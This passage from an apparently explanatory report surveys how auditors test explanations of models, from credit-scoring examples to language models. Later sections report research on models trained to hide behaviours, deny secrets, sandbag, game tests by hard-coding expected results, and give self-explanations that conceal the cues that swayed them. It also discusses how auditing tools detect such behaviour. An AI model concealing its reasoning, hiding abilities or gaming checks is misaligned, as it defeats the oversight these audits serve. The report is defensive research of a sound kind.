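The auditor chooses a threshold γ for an acceptable local loss and estimates the explainability loss, which is the share of explanations whose local loss is at least γ. An average local loss would not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones.

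The locality λ is the smallest share of real cases that any of the regions covers. In the credit model, with all 16 kinds of applicant equally common, the lender could explain the refusal by any of these rules:

| Everyone with these factors is refused | Local loss | Share of cases covered |
|---|---|---|
| Short history, high utilisation | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Short history, high utilisation, delinquency | 0 | 1/8 |
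| All four factors | 0 | 1/16 |

With γ at 0.1, the first rule is unacceptable. The other two are never wrong, but the second is more useful than the third because it covers more people.

Many explanations don't state the region of inputs over which they hold. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that for complex models such explanations give no tangible information about the model. To make them informative, the provider would also have to assert that the model is simple, or that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the case. An auditor can therefore ask the provider to state a region for each explanation, so that other cases in the region can contradict it.

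### How many cases the auditor needs

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's auditor cannot choose any inputs and has only a random sample of real cases, much as a group of applicants would if they pooled their letters. The auditor splits the sample in two and uses one part to test the explanations in the other. Apart from constants and logarithms, this procedure needs at most

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ · γ² · ε₁²)

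cases. Here ε₂ is the permitted error in the share of bad explanations, and ε₁ is the permitted relative error in the threshold. With γ and ε₁ both at 0.1, the auditor has to measure each local loss to within about 0.01, which takes some 10,000 cases inside the region. If the region covers one case in a hundred, the auditor needs about a million cases in all. The first term is negligible by comparison, at 100 cases for ε₂ = 0.1.

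A cleverer procedure could not escape the dependence on λ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also prove that, whatever procedure the auditor uses, some model and explainer will defeat it with probability at least 1/3 if the sample has no more than

*c*₀ / ( ε · λ^(1 − *c*₁·ε) )

cases, where ε is the larger of the two tolerances and *c*₀ and *c*₁ are constants. For small tolerances, this minimum grows roughly as 1/λ, like the upper bound. The defeating explainer can be as simple as Anchors, with a box for each region and a single decision inside it. The theorem requires both tolerances to be below 1/48 and the data to include something like a continuous feature, so it does not cover the credit model's four yes-or-no factors.

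To show how small λ can become, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg imagine cases spread equally over three concentric spheres in *d* dimensions, with small gaps between them. The model gives one answer on the inner and outer spheres and the other answer on the middle one. The provider explains a case on the outer sphere with a linear rule that applies inside a ball around the case. If the ball is large, the spheres curve too much for a flat boundary to separate the answers, and the local loss is at least 1/6. A ball small enough for a lower loss contains at most a fraction 3^(1−*d*) of all cases.

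| Smallest region | Share of cases covered (λ) | Cases needed, γ = ε₁ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One case in a hundred | 0.01 | 1 million |
| Three spheres, 10 dimensions | 3⁻⁹, or 1 in 19,683 | 200 million |
| Three spheres, 20 dimensions | 3⁻¹⁹, or about 1 in 1.2 billion | 12 trillion |

No lender has 12 trillion applicants, but the last column shows how many cases the known procedure needs, which is not a proven minimum. With both tolerances at 0.01, the constants in the proof give a lower bound of at most a few hundred cases for ten dimensions and more than 10¹⁸ for fifty. Such audits are therefore impossible for models with many features, but a better procedure might make them practical for models with about ten.

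Locality also depends on the smallest region. If only 2 per cent of applicants have very small regions, the auditor can set those applicants aside and accept an extra uncertainty of 2 percentage points in the explainability loss. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect small regions to be typical of high-dimensional data, but for real explainers they rely on an informal argument about images. They consider Anchors auditable on tabular data with few features. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026), whose results apply directly to auditing Anchors, supports the negative result for small regions.

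The theorems do not apply to refusal notices based on SHAP, because Shapley values come with no region. Passing the audit is necessary but not sufficient for trust, since a provider can achieve a low local loss with true rules that draw attention away from the feature an applicant would want to challenge.

### What chosen queries change

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never audit explanations this way, and that only an auditor with more access to the model could. Even ordinary queries remove part of the obstacle, because an auditor who can submit invented inputs does not have to wait for real applicants to fall inside a region. Testing 100 explanations with 10,000 queries each takes a million queries, however small the regions are.

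Choosing realistic inputs is difficult. On the three spheres, almost every random point inside a ball would fall in the gaps, where there are no real cases and the model may output anything. The local loss covers only real cases, so the auditor needs to know what they look like inside the region. For a lender's model, the auditor needs input access, and perhaps also a statistical model of the applicants if the region contains too few of them. The auditor can avoid this problem when the provider claims that a rule has no exceptions, because one realistic counterexample refutes the claim.

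### When honest explanations save queries

*XAudit* reports that honest explanations can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs, by an amount that varies greatly with the kind of explanation. The auditor wants to know whether a model is sensitive to a particular feature, such as sex. Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of applicants who differ only in that feature. If the feature changes the decision for one pair in a hundred, the auditor needs about 300 pairs to have a 95 per cent chance of finding such a pair.

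If the model is linear and the counterfactual is honest, an auditor needs only one query to find the direction of the model's weights, because the change from the queried point to the nearest point with the opposite decision is parallel to them. For example, suppose a lender refuses anyone for whom 3·*a* + 2.5·*b* + 0·*c* exceeds 6, where *a*, *b* and *c* are numerical features. For an applicant with *a* = *b* = 2, the nearest approved point reduces *a* by 0.98 and *b* by 0.82 and leaves *c* unchanged. The auditor can conclude that the lender ignores *c*.

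This inference depends on the model being linear. In the credit example, with the cut-off at 6, the nearest counterfactual changes only history or only utilisation. An auditor who concluded from this that the lender ignores delinquency would be wrong, because delinquency changes the score by 3 points.

*XAudit* also covers decision trees whose owner reveals the path of questions behind each decision. On a credit default data set with a tree 15 questions deep, the auditor needed 54 queries on average to find that the tree used sex, compared with 905 for random testing. Rules from Anchors don't reduce the number of queries in the worst case, because a correct rule can be too narrow to be informative. With typical rules for a linear model on the Adult data, the auditor needed less than half as many queries as without rules.

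The auditor loses these savings if the provider lies. If the provider answers every query from a different model, the auditor cannot detect this from the answers, so *XAudit* suggests giving the model to a trusted third party to answer the queries. If the decisions are genuine and only the explanations are false, the auditor can test a counterfactual by submitting it and then searching for a closer one. To test a rule, the auditor can draw cases that satisfy it and count the exceptions. By the formula in *XAudit*, measuring a rule's error rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 740 cases. Without relying on the rule, the auditor could probably detect a feature that changes the decision in 5 per cent of pairs by testing only 59 random pairs. *XAudit* therefore recommends ignoring such rules when the provider is likely to lie, which agrees with Bordt and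 colleagues' advice.

### Proving that an explanation was computed correctly

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the earlier *XAudit*, describes a system meant to prevent a provider from switching models or altering the calculation. The system uses cryptography to let an applicant check a single explanation without seeing the model or collecting other people's notices. It works in four steps.

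1. Before any decisions, the lender publishes a commitment, a string calculated from the model's numbers. Nobody can recover the numbers from it, and the lender cannot later pass off another model as the committed one.
2. For each applicant, the lender calculates the decision and a LIME explanation, using settings that it has either published or committed to.
3. It sends the applicant both results with a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of data showing that the lender followed the agreed calculation with the committed numbers. The proof reveals nothing else about those numbers.
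4. The applicant's computer checks the proof.

LIME uses random variants of the case, so a dishonest lender could repeat the calculation until it liked the result. To prevent this, ExpProof determines the variants from two random numbers, one that the lender commits to in advance and one that the applicant supplies. To save time, the proof shows only that the weights are close to the best possible ones, which is easier than repeating LIME's search for them.

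Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three data sets with 14 to 23 features. For small neural networks with two layers of 16 units, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce on a server with 64 processors and 0.12 seconds to check, and occupied at most 13 kilobytes. A variant that first finds the nearest point with the opposite decision took nearly five minutes to produce a proof. One version of LIME averaged 1.17 minutes per proof. At that rate, a lender with 10,000 applicants a day would need eight or nine such servers, each producing one proof at a time. The networks were tiny compared with the credit models in Blattner and Spiess's study, some of which used 652 features, so these times and sizes may not apply to such models. Converting the networks to a number format that the cryptography can handle reduced their accuracy by about 1 per cent.

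The proof guarantees that the explanation was calculated correctly, but not that it is a good explanation. LIME's main reason for the credit refusal depends on the width used, and the lender could commit to any width and still produce valid proofs for every applicant. The proof also doesn't show that the input was right. If a credit bureau wrongly reported high utilisation, the lender could still prove how its model treated that false record.

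Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that a lender could train the model itself to give harmless explanations for biased decisions. The commitment would then bind the lender to a misleading model. As a remedy, they suggest proofs of how the lender trained its model, but their system does not include such proofs.

Later researchers have applied similar ideas to other compute-intensive calculations. In *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025) consider claims about how a prediction would change if the model had been trained on different data. An untrusted party does most of the computation, but the verifier still has to retrain the model several times, so it needs the training procedure as well as the data. The number of retrainings grows as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, regardless of the size of the data set. An error of 0.1 requires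 on the order of 100 retrainings. *ZK-Value* (2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs for a Shapley-type score of each training record's value.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) covers protocols for checking claims about the share of generated inputs on which a fixed model meets a yes-or-no criterion. The owner runs most of the evaluations, and the auditor checks far fewer. The criterion can be that a surrogate makes the same decision as the model, so a lender could use such a protocol to support a claim about the surrogate's fidelity, measured by its agreement rate. However, the claim would apply only to the generated applicants, who may not resemble the lender's real ones.

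## What access to parameters adds

Most of the tests so far need only queries, sometimes combined with real applications. Researchers disagree about whether that is enough for an audit. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only query a system cannot examine it rigorously. Cen and Alur call query access the minimum for a meaningful audit in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*.

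### Necessary or sufficient

Both papers could be right, because query access can be necessary without being sufficient. Cen and Alur compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model's structure and the trained model. Only the trained model shows how the deployed system behaves, because the same data and procedure can produce many different models. Of the ways to access the trained model, they prefer to start with queries, because queries expose the fewest trade secrets and an auditor can repeat the same test after the provider changes the model's design. They also say that queries are not always enough. Citing Casper and colleagues, they concede that access to a model's internals can help a provider learn more about how to correct a fault.

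The main disagreement is about how much more access auditors should get. Cen and Alur think full access to the training process is often unnecessary, because an audit meant for many systems cannot be tailored to each one. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have the parameters, gradients and development records whenever an audit requires a high level of scrutiny.

Each side also overstates its case. Cen and Alur write that the results of query audits are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, but a provider can answer the auditor from a different model, a problem they list for future work. Casper and colleagues warn that many query-based counterfactuals mislead because they do not reliably identify which inputs cause an output. This warning does not apply to a counterfactual the auditor has tested. If lowering only the utilisation turns a refusal into an approval, that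 change caused the approval.

The access needed to check an explanation depends on what it claims. One query is enough to check a claim about how a single change would affect the score. A claim that the model never does something is much harder to check. Suppose a lender's model contains an extra term that affects one possible application in 100,000. An auditor who submits 10,000 random applications has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Casper and colleagues note that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot guarantee that none exists without further assumptions.

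The inside of a model can provide better evidence for such claims. Suppose the credit model is a small neural network that first calculates

*m* = ReLU(H + U − 1)

and then the score 4·*m* + 3·D + 2.5·Q. ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. So *m* is 1 for applicants with both a short history and high utilisation, and 0 for everyone else. The second step receives only *m*, D and Q, so it cannot distinguish an applicant with only a short history from one with only high utilisation or neither. An auditor who can read the network knows this without testing anybody.

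Casper and colleagues give a similar example about a language model that might pander to its users' politics. If no classifier could distinguish conservative users from liberal ones using the model's internal numbers, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any set of sample conversations. But an auditor can only try some classifiers, and a more powerful one might succeed where those failed.

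An auditor also cannot check some claims about how a model calculates by querying it. A second lender could use ReLU(H + 2·U − 2) in place of *m*. This expression is also 1 for applicants with both problems and 0 for everyone else, so the two lenders give all 16 possible applicants the same scores. An auditor who can query only these applicants could not tell which network produced the scores.

### Attributions from gradients

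An auditor with parameter access can calculate the rate at which the output changes with each feature (the gradient) for all features at once by working backwards through the network. With queries alone, the auditor has to change each feature slightly and measure how the output changes, which takes 653 queries for a model with 652 features.

The gradient at the applicant's own position can be a poor explanation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The output is 1 for an input of 2 and 0 for a reference input of 0, and only *x* can have caused the difference. But the gradient at 2 is 0, so an explanation based on it attributes none of the difference to *x*.

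Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the gradient along the whole straight line from the reference input *x*′ to the input *x*:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α·(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. The method is complete in the sense defined earlier, so the numbers add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′). This is because, as α increases, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum of each feature's gradient times (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ). Adding up these changes from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in the output.

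To apply the method to the credit formula, an auditor must allow fractional values, such as half a delinquency. At the point α on the line from the spotless reference applicant to the denied one, all four factors equal α. The gradient for history is 4·U = 4α, which averages 2 along the line. Utilisation also gets 2, delinquency 3 and inquiries 2.5, the same as the baseline Shapley values. The two methods agree for any formula that only adds and multiplies different yes-or-no factors.

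In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over *m* evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 per cent of the right answer, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend checking the total and adding points if it is wrong. For the credit formula, 20 points give history and utilisation 2.1 each and a total of 9.7 instead of 9.5. This method takes less computation than estimating Shapley values. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, one random order of the features takes 10,000 calls to the network, and a good Shapley estimate needs many such orders.

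The next table shows the results of applying integrated gradients to four versions of the credit model that agree on every applicant's score. In the last version, the network receives utilisation as a percentage and counts anything above 70 as high. The reference applicant's utilisation is 10 per cent and the denied applicant's is 80 per cent.

| How the model obtains the 4 points | H | U | D | Q | Total | Two largest |
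|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4·H·U | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 | Delinquency, inquiries |
| 4·ReLU(H + U − 1) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 | Delinquency, inquiries |
| 4·ReLU(H + 2·U − 2) | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 | Delinquency, utilisation |
| 4·H if utilisation exceeds 70 per cent | 0.6 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 6.1 | Delinquency, inquiries |

In the third version, utilisation replaces inquiries on a two-item notice, although every applicant gets the same score as in the first two. The difference comes entirely from how the model scores fractional factor values, which no real applicant has. In the fourth version, the score jumps at 70 per cent utilisation and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient is 0 wherever it is defined and utilisation is attributed nothing. The total is 3.4 points short, which an auditor would notice by checking it. Calculating the gradient at more points does not help, because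 completeness requires a function without jumps. This requirement also rules out decision trees.

Sundararajan and colleagues also require an attribution method to be implementation invariant, meaning that two networks must get the same attributions if they give the same output for every possible input, including fractional ones. This is sensible for a notice to an applicant, but it means that an auditor cannot use integrated gradients to tell which of two equivalent calculations a model performs. If the lender's interface accepted any number as input, an auditor could estimate integrated gradients with about 13,000 queries for 652 features and 20 points. Parameter access would then save work without adding information. It does add information if the interface accepts only whole values, or if the model reads text, because an auditor cannot change a word slightly. For text, the auditor takes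 the gradient with respect to the lists of numbers into which the model converts words.

The choice of reference input is as open as it is for Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an input that the model scores near zero and that contains no information, such as a black image. For text, they set all the numbers that represent the words to zero, which does not correspond to any text but works well in their experience.

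Sundararajan and colleagues also prove that integrated gradients is the only single-path method that treats interchangeable features alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance. Shapley values also treat interchangeable features alike, but they average over many paths. The two methods disagree about the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂) when the input is (1, 3) and the reference is (0, 0). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to *x*₁, the smaller value, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective. They add that their method does not address interactions between features or the logic a network uses. Auditors most need to look inside the model when they check claims about these.

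### Scrambling the model

An auditor who can change a model's parameters can test whether an explanation depends on them. If the auditor replaces the 4, 3 and 2.5 in the credit network with random numbers, the explanation of the refusal should change. If it still gives delinquency 3 points, it does not describe what the model learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied this test to methods that highlight the important pixels of an image. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, until no learned parameters remained. In a second version, they randomized each layer separately and kept the others as trained. After each step they compared the new saliency map with the original, using the rank correlation of the pixels and two measures of visual similarity. The networks ranged from a small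 one for handwritten digits to Inception v3, a large network for classifying photographs.

When the researchers scrambled parts of the network, maps of plain gradients changed as they should, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer. Guided backpropagation also calculates gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers scrambled. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without a trained model. People had found such maps convincing because they would expect the evidence for "bird" to be at the bird's outlines.

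The result for integrated gradients depended on the measure. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out the bird after scrambling several layers, and the rank correlation stayed high when they ignored the signs of the attributions. With the signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers.

Some of this similarity is expected, because integrated gradients gives 0 to every feature that has the same value in the input and the reference, whatever the model's parameters are. Suppose a credit model has ten features and an applicant differs from the reference in two of them, both of which raise the score. As long as the scrambled model also responds to both, the rank correlation ignoring signs is at least 0.98, even if their order reverses. If scrambling makes the weaker of the two lower the score instead, the correlation with signs can fall to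 0.11. An auditor should therefore keep the signs and leave out features that must receive 0.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) raises a different objection, that the test's outcome depends on the images used. It uses images that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passes on these tasks, because its maps highlight the object that determines the answer and differ visibly from those of a random network. According to the paper, this test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients. In an image with only one object, a correct map can be hard to distinguish from an edge detector's output, so the earlier failure may be due as much to the photographs as to the method.

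Passing this test is weak evidence that an explanation is accurate. A method that ranked the credit factors in exactly the wrong order would still pass, because its answer would change whenever the parameters changed. The test is most useful for catching explanations that ignore the model, such as the perfectly stable one that gives every applicant the same reasons. Adebayo and colleagues also compared a normal network with one they had trained on shuffled labels, which requires being able to retrain the model.

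### Changing activations

A network's activations are the numbers it calculates between its input and its output, such as *m* in the credit network. Reading *m* shows that the network has detected the combination of short history and high utilisation. It doesn't show that the combination affects the score, because the next step might multiply *m* by 0.

To find out, the auditor can run the network on the denied applicant, set *m* to 0 partway through, and let the calculation continue. The score falls from 9.5 to 5.5. Setting *m* to 1 for the spotless reference applicant raises the score from 0 to 4. Both results support the claim that this activation causes the extra 4 points.

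With a model this small, the auditor could have learned the same thing by changing the history. The intervention is more useful when the model represents a concept that has no input column. Suppose a larger network combines the length of the credit history, the kinds of account and two hundred other features into an activation that closely tracks the applicant's age. An auditor who can only query the model cannot change this activation without changing some of those features, which may also affect the score in other ways. An auditor who can change activations can hold it at its average value and leave everything else alone. If the scores do not change, the model is probably not using this estimate of age, even though an auditor can read it from the activation.

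The word "probably" is necessary because a network may calculate the same quantity twice. If the credit network calculated *m* in two places and used the larger result, switching off either calculation would change nothing, but switching off both would take away 4 points. Like removing input features, intervening can also create combinations that never occur in a real run, and the output may then reflect the unusual combination more than the mechanism.

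Researchers also use interventions more loosely, to push a language model towards revealing something. One tool in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the activations for dishonest answers from those for honest ones and adds the difference to the model's activations while it replies. Models steered this way often confessed to faults they did not have, so a confession can be false even when the intervention certainly caused it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding random noise to activations, to disrupt models that were concealing something, helped little. An intervention is better evidence when the auditor states beforehand which activation should matter and how the output should change.

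### Surrogates built from the inside

A large language model has far too many activations to test one by one, and a single one seldom has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a surrogate for the activations at one place in the network. It rewrites them as

*a* ≈ *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ·*d*ᵢ

where *a* is the list of activations, *b* a constant list, each *d*ᵢ a fixed pattern and *f*ᵢ the strength of that pattern in the current text. Training makes the sum match *a* closely while keeping nearly all the strengths at 0, so only a few patterns, called features, need an explanation at any moment. People or another language model then describe each feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. These descriptions can be wrong even if the autoencoder itself fits well.

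An auditor also has to choose which features to read. Cywiński and colleagues ranked them by

score = (average strength in the selected text) · log(1/*d*)

where *d* is here the share of all text in which the feature is active. With natural logarithms, a feature active in half of all text has its strength multiplied by 0.7, and one active in a ten-thousandth of it by 9.2. This removes features that are always present, but it could also hide a common feature that matters.

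A transcoder approximates a step of the calculation rather than its result. It takes the activations that enter a layer and predicts what the layer adds, again using a few active features. Replacing the original layers throughout a model with transcoders produces a replacement model, and an attribution graph traces how its features lead from one prompt to one output. Because transcoders are inexact, the graph needs error terms for whatever they miss.

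An auditor can judge the accuracy of an internal surrogate in at least two ways. They can measure how much of the variation in the model's activations the surrogate reproduces, or replace those activations with the surrogate's and measure how much the output changes. A small error in the activations can change the output greatly, and a large one may not change it at all.

A surrogate that is accurate on average can also be badly wrong in the case under examination. Suppose half of the lender's applicants have a delinquency, half have many inquiries, and one in 50 has both a short history and high utilisation, with these three conditions independent of one another. An internal surrogate that represents delinquency and inquiries but replaces *m* with its average still reproduces 92 per cent of the variation in scores. For the denied applicant, it gives a score of 5.6 instead of 9.5. Adding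 an error term of 3.9 would correct the total but leave 41 per cent of this applicant's score unexplained. An auditor should ask for the unexplained share in each case, because denied applicants are often the unusual ones.

Two surrogates can also be exact and still describe the model differently. For example, if a layer stores H and U separately, one autoencoder might learn the features "short history" and "high utilisation". Another, trained from a different random seed, might learn "both", "short history only" and "high utilisation only". Each reproduces the layer perfectly for every applicant, but for the denied applicant the first has two active features and the second has only one, "both". If an explanation names features of this kind, the auditor should train the autoencoder several times and check which features recur.

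The same ambiguity affects circuits, which are small parts of a network thought to produce a particular behaviour. Researchers often test a circuit by switching off the rest of the network and checking that the behaviour survives. In the credit network that calculates *m* twice, either of the parts that calculate it passes this test on its own. An auditor who stopped after finding one would have correctly identified a part that can produce the behaviour, but would not have a complete account of how the network produces it.

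### Do auditors with more access find more?

Exercises with known answers can test whether these tools help. Researchers train a model to behave in some hidden way, and auditors who do not know the behaviour try to identify it. The auditors produce what this report calls a global explanation, and the organisers check its accuracy. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered that a model had learned to exploit its reward system. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a team looking for models that hid their abilities. The team classified one of five models correctly with queries and readings of activations, and two of five once it could also train them.

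Cywiński and colleagues compared tools more systematically. They trained one group of models to give hints about a secret word, another to follow a coded instruction, and a third to answer as if they knew the user's gender. All the models denied their secrets when asked. The auditor was a smaller language model that saw an exchange and the output of one tool.

When the auditor saw ordinary conversations, information from activations raised its success rate in most cases. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues then took the same information from the original model, which had never learned the secret. The advantage disappeared, except for some coded instructions that the original model could already read. This control is worth copying because it shows that the auditor had learned about the trained model and was not just guessing better from more hints.

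Query techniques worked best when the auditor confronted the models directly. They had success rates above 90 per cent for the coded instruction and the user's gender, while tools that read activations gave a smaller improvement over plain questioning. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, in which case the activations at that moment do not contain the secret. The most effective techniques required control over more of the text than an ordinary chat window allows, so there are different levels of query access. Almost no technique worked well for the secret word in these confrontations.

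In an earlier draft of their study, the internal tools were far more effective at uncovering the secret word. The researchers had trained those models on little except the secret, which left unusually clear traces in the activations. When they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, the internal tools' advantage shrank. Other tests on purpose-built models may overstate how well internal tools work for the same reason.

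*AuditBench* is the largest of these comparisons. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, each given one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russian interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour using either sample conversations or documents that described it, and then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways. An automated investigator, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any of them was right.

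| What the investigator had in addition to chat | Access | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Queries | 35.5% |
| Many varied prompts from a second language model (three tools) | Queries | 51.6–58.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | Queries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Changing activations | 22.3% |

Together, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. The rate hardly changed for models that had learned from conversations and received the same weaker training, and it fell by 3 to 4 percentage points for both groups with the stronger training. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any group. On the hardest models, no tool of any kind improved on plain chat by more than about 2 points.

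*AuditBench* shows that more access can make an automated auditor less successful, because the auditor may not ignore a tool that doesn't help. Every investigator with an internal tool could also chat with the model, so a fall in success means that the tool distracted it. Honesty steering produced false confessions, which led the investigator to look for faults that did not exist. In other runs, the investigator had the right evidence but did not recognize what it meant. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

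Sparse autoencoders did help in individual cases. One of the document-trained models with the weaker training argued against AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. Auditors using only chat exposed this behavior in one of 16 runs. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised that to eight, because auditors could use features about regulation to decide what to ask. With two of the tools that generate varied prompts, they exposed it in 15 runs.

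Part of the gap in these results comes from the design of the tools, so the results do not show that parameter access adds little. The sparse autoencoder read activations from 50 general prompts fixed in advance, whereas the investigator could specify what kind of prompt the best query tools produced. A behaviour that appears only in certain conversations might never have activated the relevant features. Sheshadri and colleagues also expect that a stronger investigator might make better use of the tools.

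The exercise also suits queries, because a behaviour such as flattery consists of outputs that anyone who asks the right questions will see. Investigators did not have to explain how the model produced any of the 14 behaviours. For the lender, this would be like discovering that short history and high utilisation together carry a 4-point penalty, but not which of two equivalent networks applies it. Sheshadri and colleagues add that a deliberately trained behaviour may be easier to find than one that emerges by accident. Their main results rest on a single model from 2024.

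### Access without a copy

To address providers' fear that an auditor with parameter access will leak the model, Casper and colleagues propose giving auditors access without a copy. The provider can keep the parameters on its own servers and run any analyses the auditor requests, including computing gradients and changing activations. The auditor might first develop the tests on a mock version of the model. For work that needs unrestricted access, auditors could come to a secure room on the provider's premises, as nuclear inspectors visit plants.

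The results of an analysis can still reveal parameters. In the credit model, the gradient for delinquency is 3, which is the parameter itself. If a lender's score were a weighted sum of 652 features, one gradient would reveal every weight. But 653 queries would reveal them too, so refusing gradients would do little to protect such a model. The risk is harder to judge for large networks. Casper and colleagues warn that certain products of parameters and activations might allow someone to reconstruct the model, and they suggest a procedure in which the developer can object to a particular request and someone else decides.

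An auditor who works through the provider's servers also has to trust that the right model is running there. The auditor can check this by submitting past applications to the unaltered model and comparing its decisions with those the applicants received, which requires input access and the lender's records of its decisions. A mismatch would expose a substitute, but matching decisions would not prove that the lender honestly made the changes the auditor requested to the parameters or activations.

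## Explanations that language models give of themselves

An auditor can ask a language model why it gave an answer, which is impossible with a credit formula. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model that decides on each application and explains its decision. The model might give the denied applicant a self-explanation such as "Refused because of late payments and many recent inquiries." Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. An auditor can obtain a self-explanation with one query, and the chain of thought too if the provider shows it.

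Either text can sound convincing but describe the model wrongly. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified for a nursing job, and repeated the question 100 times. It chose the woman 74 per cent of the time and cited the candidates' age, skills and character, but never gender. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, the model chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70 per cent of the time and again never mentioned gender.

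### Why attribution scores do not fit prose

Scores such as infidelity are calculated from an attribution's numbers, and the lender's sentence contains none. An auditor could turn the sentence into a list of two factors and calculate the list's comprehensiveness, but a list can't express everything that prose can. For example, "The short credit history counted only because utilisation was high" correctly describes the product H·U, which no list or attribution can do. Omissions are also ambiguous. Leaving out utilisation may imply that it had no effect, or the model may just have kept its answer short.

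A language model's decisions are also partly random. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers to the same question, and different explanations, from one run to the next. It argues that existing tests of accuracy therefore do not suit self-explanations. Asking for an explanation can also make a model's predictions worse, so an auditor who requests reasons may get different decisions from those the applicants received.

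### Planting a cue

According to Matton and colleagues, a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues was one of the first to document untrue self-explanations. The study led to a four-step test.

1. Ask the model a question without any cue.
2. Ask it again with a cue that favours one answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor would choose B.
3. Keep the cases in which the cue changed the answer.
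4. Count how many of the explanations in these cases acknowledge the cue.

Randomness complicates the third step. Suppose the auditor adds "The branch manager would refuse this one" to an application. The model refuses in 30 of 100 runs without the remark and in 80 of 100 with it, and 40 of those 80 refusals come with an explanation that mentions the manager. The plain rate is 50 per cent. But as many as 30 of the 80 refusals might have happened anyway, and their explanations had no cue to acknowledge. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) corrects for this with

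score = min( *m* / *R*, 1 ), where *R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

Here *m* is the share of cued answers whose text reveals the cue, *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the rates of the cued answer with and without the cue, and *R* is the smallest share of cued answers that the cue could have caused. In the example, *R* is 50/80 and the score is 0.8. This score is generous because all 40 mentions are assumed to be in refusals that the cue caused.

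Published rates are often much lower. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen, Benton and colleagues in which reasoning models that had used a hint revealed it in only 1 to 20 per cent of cases. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that low rates for Claude and DeepSeek-R1 might reflect those particular models. Young (2026), also cited in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, found that the accuracy of written reasoning ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across 12 openly available models, and that training method predicted accuracy better than model size did. An auditor therefore cannot assume that one model's rate applies to another.

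Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that cue tests only work on models that are swayed by cues, and newer models increasingly are not. If the manager's remark changed only one decision in a hundred, the auditor would have to test 3,000 applications to collect 30 explanations of changed decisions. Good results on cue tests also may not carry over to other questions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, cite a method for making written reasoning more accurate that gained 35 percentage points on cue tests but only 2 on more general questions.

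### Altering the written reasoning

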